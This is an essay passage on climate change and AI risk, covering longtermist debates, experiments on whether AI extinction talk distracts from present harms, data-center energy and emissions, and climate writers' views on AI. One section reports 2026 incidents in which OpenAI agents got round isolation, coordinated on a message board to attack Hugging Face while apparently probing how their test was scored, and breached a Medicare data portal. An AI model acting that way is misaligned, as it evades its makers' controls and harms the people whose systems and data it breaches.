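Ord's low figure for climate change annoys people who think it plays down a disaster. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, argued in Current Affairs that warming will bring famines, wars and mass migrations even without a runaway effect (*The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, 2021). Torres then accused longtermists in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists of painting a "rosy picture" of the crisis (*What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change*, 2022).

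Readers responded in the comments under the article. One went through the longtermist works that Torres had cited and found warnings of hunger, refugee crises and millions of people in poverty. John Halstead, a longtermist researcher, did not take a rosy view of climate change, though people can dispute how he ranked it. He had called it "one of the most important problems in the world" but thought other problems were more pressing because they were so neglected.

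Torres had also claimed that the philosopher William MacAskill listed five climate experts in the acknowledgments of his book *What We Owe the Future* without consulting them. Someone who had worked on the book replied that the team had contacted all five. Four had given advice, and the fifth had been too busy and was listed by mistake, according to the reply, which added that the team had asked 106 experts for feedback.

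Torres had a stronger case on farming. MacAskill had guessed that agriculture would still be possible in most regions after 15°C of warming, because the heat would not pass the lethal limits for crops. Another commenter pointed out that those limits, about 45°C to 47°C, are the wrong ones to use, because corn and rice can survive but lose nearly all their grain if temperatures reach the low thirties while they are flowering.

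Much of the remaining disagreement is about the definition of "existential." A disaster that killed billions of people would not count if the survivors eventually rebuilt. Ord thinks disasters on that scale are much more likely than extinction, but he leaves them out of his figures. Robinson expects a few people to survive even a wrecked biosphere, so whether the catastrophe he fears is existential depends on whether they could ever recover. That question matters a great deal to longtermists, but a ranking of existential risks is a poor guide for anyone whose main aim is to prevent billions of deaths.

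Climate change can also make other dangers worse. According to Wiblin and colleagues, Ord thinks war between great powers adds more than one percentage point to existential risk this century. If droughts and migration made that contribution a tenth larger, they would add at least another 1 in 1,000, as much as his whole estimate for climate change. So the figure in the table probably understates how much cutting emissions would reduce existential risk, even by his own estimates. The indirect effect would still have to be very large for climate change to pose as much risk as AI.

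### Future generations

Despite these differences, Robinson and the longtermists both reject the idea that a person's suffering counts for less because it happens later. They can accept discounting future money, but not future people. The fictional agency in *The Ministry for the Future* exists to defend that principle.

Robinson and longtermists differ on how far ahead to count. Robinson's policies, including his payments to petrostates and the hundred-year bonds behind the novel's carbon coin, run for about a century. Longtermists count everyone who might live before humanity ends, perhaps a million years or more from now. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, extinction would prevent 13 billion births over a century and 130 trillion over a million years, so the longer view makes it 10,000 times worse. A famine that kills a billion people would equal about 8% of the first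 total but less than 0.001% of the second. Robinson can therefore value future people just as much as Ord does and still put the famine first.

But the case for working on AI no longer depends on longtermism. Gowers counted only people who are alive now, and if Christiano is right about the next three years, the danger falls well within Robinson's century. People who reject longtermism therefore still have to decide whether Christiano is right.

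In an essay that Resilience (2022) published, a climate campaigner opposes longtermism, even though he has spent his career trying to protect future generations from climate breakdown. Michelle Bastian, who studies how societies think about time, is suspicious of Robinson. His novel blames inaction on a "tragedy of the time horizon", in which people can't picture damage that arrives decades later. In *Is Long-Term Thinking a Trap?*, Bastian (2024) asks who can't see this damage, since many people already live with it. She thinks talk of long horizons distracts from exploitation in the present, and she calls this "chronowashing", after greenwashing.

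Her other example is a clock that Jeff Bezos is funding inside a Texas mountain, which is meant to run for 10,000 years. He budgeted $42 million for it at first, and she calculates that an Amazon delivery driver would have to work 1,346 years to earn that much. Her criticism applies more to the clock than to Robinson, who wants to pay people now for keeping carbon out of the air. They could take the money without thinking about the future.

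Robinson also disagrees with many longtermists about space. The *Stochastic Parrots* statement associated the Future of Life Institute with a vision in which people "colonize space, and create trillions of digital people" (quoted in Axbom 2023). Ord is less committed to that vision, and told the Foresight Institute in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* that people stay on Earth in some possible futures and reach distant galaxies in others. Robinson doesn't believe people will ever live around other stars, and he would put off settling Mars until they have repaired the Earth. This disagreement matters less than it seems to, because a million years on Earth alone is enough for the longtermist argument.

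The two groups disagree most about whether the economic system is itself the danger. Robinson thinks capitalism by its nature wrecks the biosphere, while most longtermists list separate threats. Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk, is an exception. He describes militaries, fossil fuel companies and Big Tech as "agents of doom". Read argues in *Is “longtermism” the cure or the sickness?* that these agents now overlap with the longtermists.

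Ord's account of AI has also moved toward Robinson's. In 2024 he said that AI labs had come to depend on giant companies for computing power, and that those companies wanted faster products and more control in return. He feared that the race between the companies would make it harder for a lab to stop when its systems became dangerous. Robinson similarly says that oil producers can't afford to stop drilling. Their remedies look similar too. Ord wants inspections of the leading AI companies and a deal with China to hold off superintelligence, while Robinson wants inspectors in the petrostates and a treaty to keep oil in the ground. But Robinson expects companies to keep starting races like the one Ord is trying to stop for as long as they profit from them.

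## Whether concern about AI comes at the expense of climate

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested Lennard's claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from the present harms of AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports their three online experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and the rest in Britain.

### Attention

The two political scientists showed most participants five news headlines, each with a short introduction. One group read only about AI causing a catastrophe, another only about present harms and a third only about benefits, while a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

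The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they did not consistently lower concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Participants thought those harms were more likely than a catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. It did not appear in the third experiment, which deserves more weight because it had 4,800 participants instead of 3,000 and each rated every statement instead of one of each kind.

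These experiments cover the present harms of AI, not climate change. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people how important other societal issues were, but their main article doesn't report the answers. A direct test would be to show people warnings about AI and then ask how much they worry about global warming, or whether they would pay more for clean power.

Research from the COVID-19 pandemic offers closer evidence. Some psychologists had argued that people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new fear reduces an old one. Elke Weber and colleagues found that worry about the virus did not reduce worry about climate change, although people paid less attention to climate. This gives the distraction claim mixed support, because politicians respond to what people talk about as well as what they fear.

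In a news release from the University of Zurich, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further than this careful summary, telling readers to assume that distraction claims are generally false. But reading five headlines is very different from following years of alarming news, and a person can worry about two problems more easily than a legislature can hold hearings on both at once.

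*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point. The survey result is evidence against individuals being distracted from climate change by concern about AI, but it doesn't show whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted. The 2023 extinction statement was an attempt to influence all three. Determining whether it harmed climate policy would require evidence from budgets and government calendars, not public surveys.

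### Electricity and emissions

Data centers use electricity regardless of whether people worry about AI. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, put their consumption at 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or around 3% of world electricity demand. By November 2026, the agency's projection for 2030 had risen to about 1,000 terawatt-hours, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026).

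The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* had earlier projected 945 terawatt-hours (945 million megawatt-hours) a year. If gas plants generated all of it and emitted 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, they would emit about 380 million tons a year. That is just under 1% of the 40 billion tons that Robinson says the world emits annually, or about three and a half days of global emissions. Ten years at that rate would use up about 1% of the 400 billion tons he gives as the remaining carbon budget.

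Assuming that all the power comes from gas is crude. Solar and wind farms already supply some of it, while coal plants emit about twice as much as gas plants for the same electricity. The calculation also leaves out methane that leaks from gas wells and the emissions from making chips and concrete. Even so, the result is close to the IEA's projection of around 350 million tons in 2035. Both figures cover all data centers, including those that stream films and store photographs, so AI's share is smaller.

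Other uses of electricity are growing by much more. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) projects that world consumption will rise from 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 30,700 in 2027. Data centers would account for less than a quarter of that increase even if all their growth to 2030 came in those two years. Cooling is a larger pressure on energy supply. *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that the IEA expects cooling to account for more than 40% of the growth in world energy demand by 2035. In emerging economies outside China, about 85% of households face high heat but fewer than 20% have air conditioning. Needs like this make Robinson's complaint about clean energy going to AGI persuasive.

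A 1% share worldwide can also be a large amount in one place. Gabbatiss (2026) reports in *AI boom means US is now ‘investing more’ in fossil-fuel power* that data centers will account for half of the growth in US electricity demand through 2030. American investment in gas power tripled in 2025, partly because turbines became more expensive, and the IEA expects the country to spend more than China on fossil-fuel power plants in 2026. Kitson reports that gas will supply around 60% of the electricity for large American data centers by 2030, whereas renewables will supply around 70% in the European Union. Emissions from data centers can therefore differ greatly depending on where companies build them.

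The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas plants to power data centers by 2030, but developers had started clearing land or building on only about a fifth of the American projects it tracked. The plants that are built could run for decades, and their owners will want to keep selling gas power long after 2030, so emissions in that year are a poor measure of the damage.

A data center's neighbors may also pay more for electricity, though the IEA does not think this is inevitable. A large new customer can lower prices by sharing the fixed costs of idle power plants. But it tends to raise prices if the utility has to build new plants and lines, unless regulators make the data center pay for them.

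### Money

The largest technology companies made more than $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, and the IEA expected the total to rise by 75% in 2026, to more than $700 billion. According to the IEA's *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* (2026), the world will invest about $665 billion in renewable power that year, less than the companies are expected to spend. The world's wider spending on the energy transition, which also includes grids, storage, nuclear power and efficiency, is about $2.2 trillion, or about three times the companies' expected total.

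This comparison shows what investors value, but it does not show that AI took the money from solar power. If the companies had not bought chips, they might have bought back their own shares. They also buy a lot of clean energy. Gabbatiss reports that the technology sector accounts for around 40% of all corporate power-purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts to buy electricity, and is helping to finance new kinds of nuclear and geothermal plants.

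There is better evidence of competition for equipment. Orders for gas-fired plants reached a 25-year high in 2025, and American demand has left fewer turbines for other countries. The effect on the climate depends on what those countries do instead, such as building solar farms or keeping old coal plants running. The inequality in energy investment is clearer. Investment in power and grids for data centers was $105 billion in 2025, more than all energy investment in Africa, where over 600 million people have no electricity.

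All of this comes from building AI, and critics should not blame it on people who worry about AI. Those who want companies to slow down because of existential risk are asking for fewer data centers, at least for a while. But the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic set out to build powerful AI partly because they feared that others would build it carelessly, so concern about AI helped create two of the companies that now need the electricity.

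Concern about AI also costs money, including researchers' salaries and donors' grants. If donors moved $1 billion from climate to AI safety, they would take away less than 0.05% of the $2.2 trillion. But climate charities would lose a much larger share of their funding, because nearly all of the $2.2 trillion comes from companies and governments for projects such as solar farms and power lines, and very little of it goes to campaigning.

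### Whether AI will help the climate

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, expects AI to increase fossil fuel use for four or five years, but he told the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI". The investor Andrew Beebe takes the same position in Heatmap News' *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026), although he acknowledges that Google's emissions rose by more than 50% in five years. One of his examples is a 17-week Google trial on 2,400 transatlantic flights, part of the company's work on contrails, the heat-trapping clouds that form behind aircraft.

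The IEA calculates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy in 2035, about 3% of what the world's homes, vehicles and industries consume. That is some 3,600 terawatt-hours, nearly four times what data centers will use in 2030. But the agency also estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4%, which might cancel the savings. The savings also depend on energy companies adopting the tools. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that they are slow to do so, in part because open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption.

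In Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026), Noah Gordon accepts that AI might produce remarkable inventions before mid-century but doubts that they would change politics fast enough. Carbon removal, for example, is unprofitable, so a government would still have to pay for it even if AI invented a better machine. Robinson made a similar point about profit in 2020, and many of his readers would like Gordon's remedy, public control of AI.

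Gordon is right about carbon removal but less so about energy in general. Cheap solar power changed what politicians could safely propose. A much better battery could do that again by making clean power easier to vote for.

### How dangerous AI already is

The incidents of 2026 make it hard to believe that AI poses no serious danger and that attention to its risks is therefore wasted. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), it found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had been communicating on a message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored.

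Another OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The two cases show that agents can get around their makers' restrictions, work together in large numbers and cause trouble in pursuit of a petty goal, but not that AI will try to take over the world. The advocates' argument holds only if agents can do all of these things and AI also becomes much more capable while control stays poor.

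Climate change has killed far more people so far than AI has. Extreme heat killed an estimated 50,000 people in Europe in the summer of 2026, according to figures in 金融界. The case for ranking AI beside climate therefore depends on a forecast, and no incident can confirm Ord's estimate of 1 in 10. But it would be odd to wait for comparable deaths before acting on AI, since climate campaigners have spent decades asking governments not to do that with climate change.

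### Climate writers who worry about AI

Some of those campaigners now say the same about AI. Bill McKibben wrote *The End of Nature* (1989), one of the first popular books on global warming, and has campaigned on it ever since. In *A human environmentalism*, McKibben (2026) still calls the greenhouse effect "by far the biggest threat" to the world he loves, but not the only one. He objects to the data centers and the lost jobs, and he takes seriously the experts who think AI could kill most or all of humanity. He considers a realistic threat to billions of lives reason enough to "pull the plug".

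His main subject is meaning. He argued in 1989 that a changed climate leaves no place on Earth truly wild, and he now fears that AI will take away the struggles that make people human. That part of the essay would still apply even if AI were perfectly safe and ran on solar power.

The futurist Alex Steffen, who advises people on preparing for climate change, suggests in *Is AI digital coal?* (2026) that the AI crisis is "similar in nature" to the climate crisis, because the risks in both escalate out of sight while politicians deny them or stall. One difference he sees is that some people in AI have a commercial interest in describing the worst case, and he asks readers to imagine Exxon boasting in 1972 that its oil would melt the ice caps.

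Neither writer is an authority on machine learning, so their alarm adds little to the evidence that AI is dangerous. It is more useful as evidence on whether concern about AI distracts people from climate change. Both have spent their careers on climate, and neither has made it a lower priority out of fear of AI. McKibben did give an issue of his climate newsletter to AI, a small diversion, but he promised to return to his usual subject soon.

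### A common cause

Gordon suggests why AI risk and climate change look alike. Like Ord, he thinks competition may keep even a well-meaning AI company from slowing down, just as an oil company that stopped drilling on its own would lose business to competitors. In both industries, the owners keep the profits while other people bear much of the risk.

If so, the two movements can share some demands. For example, a government could refuse to connect a new data center until its owner had paid for enough new clean power to run it. That would cut emissions, protect other customers from higher bills and slow the growth of AI somewhat. Both movements could also benefit from laws that make companies disclose what they are doing and pay for the harm they cause. The IEA already wants technology companies to disclose more about their energy use, at least to improve its forecasts.

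The alliance has limits, though. Rules for private companies wouldn't cover most of the world's oil, because states control it. Public ownership wouldn't make AI safe either, since a government laboratory could lose control of a system just as a company could, and might keep the accident secret. Climate campaigners also need industry to build solar farms, power lines and batteries much faster, while many people who fear AI want industry to build less. A law that speeds up permits for power lines would help both the climate and data centers, so the two groups could easily end up on opposite sides of it.
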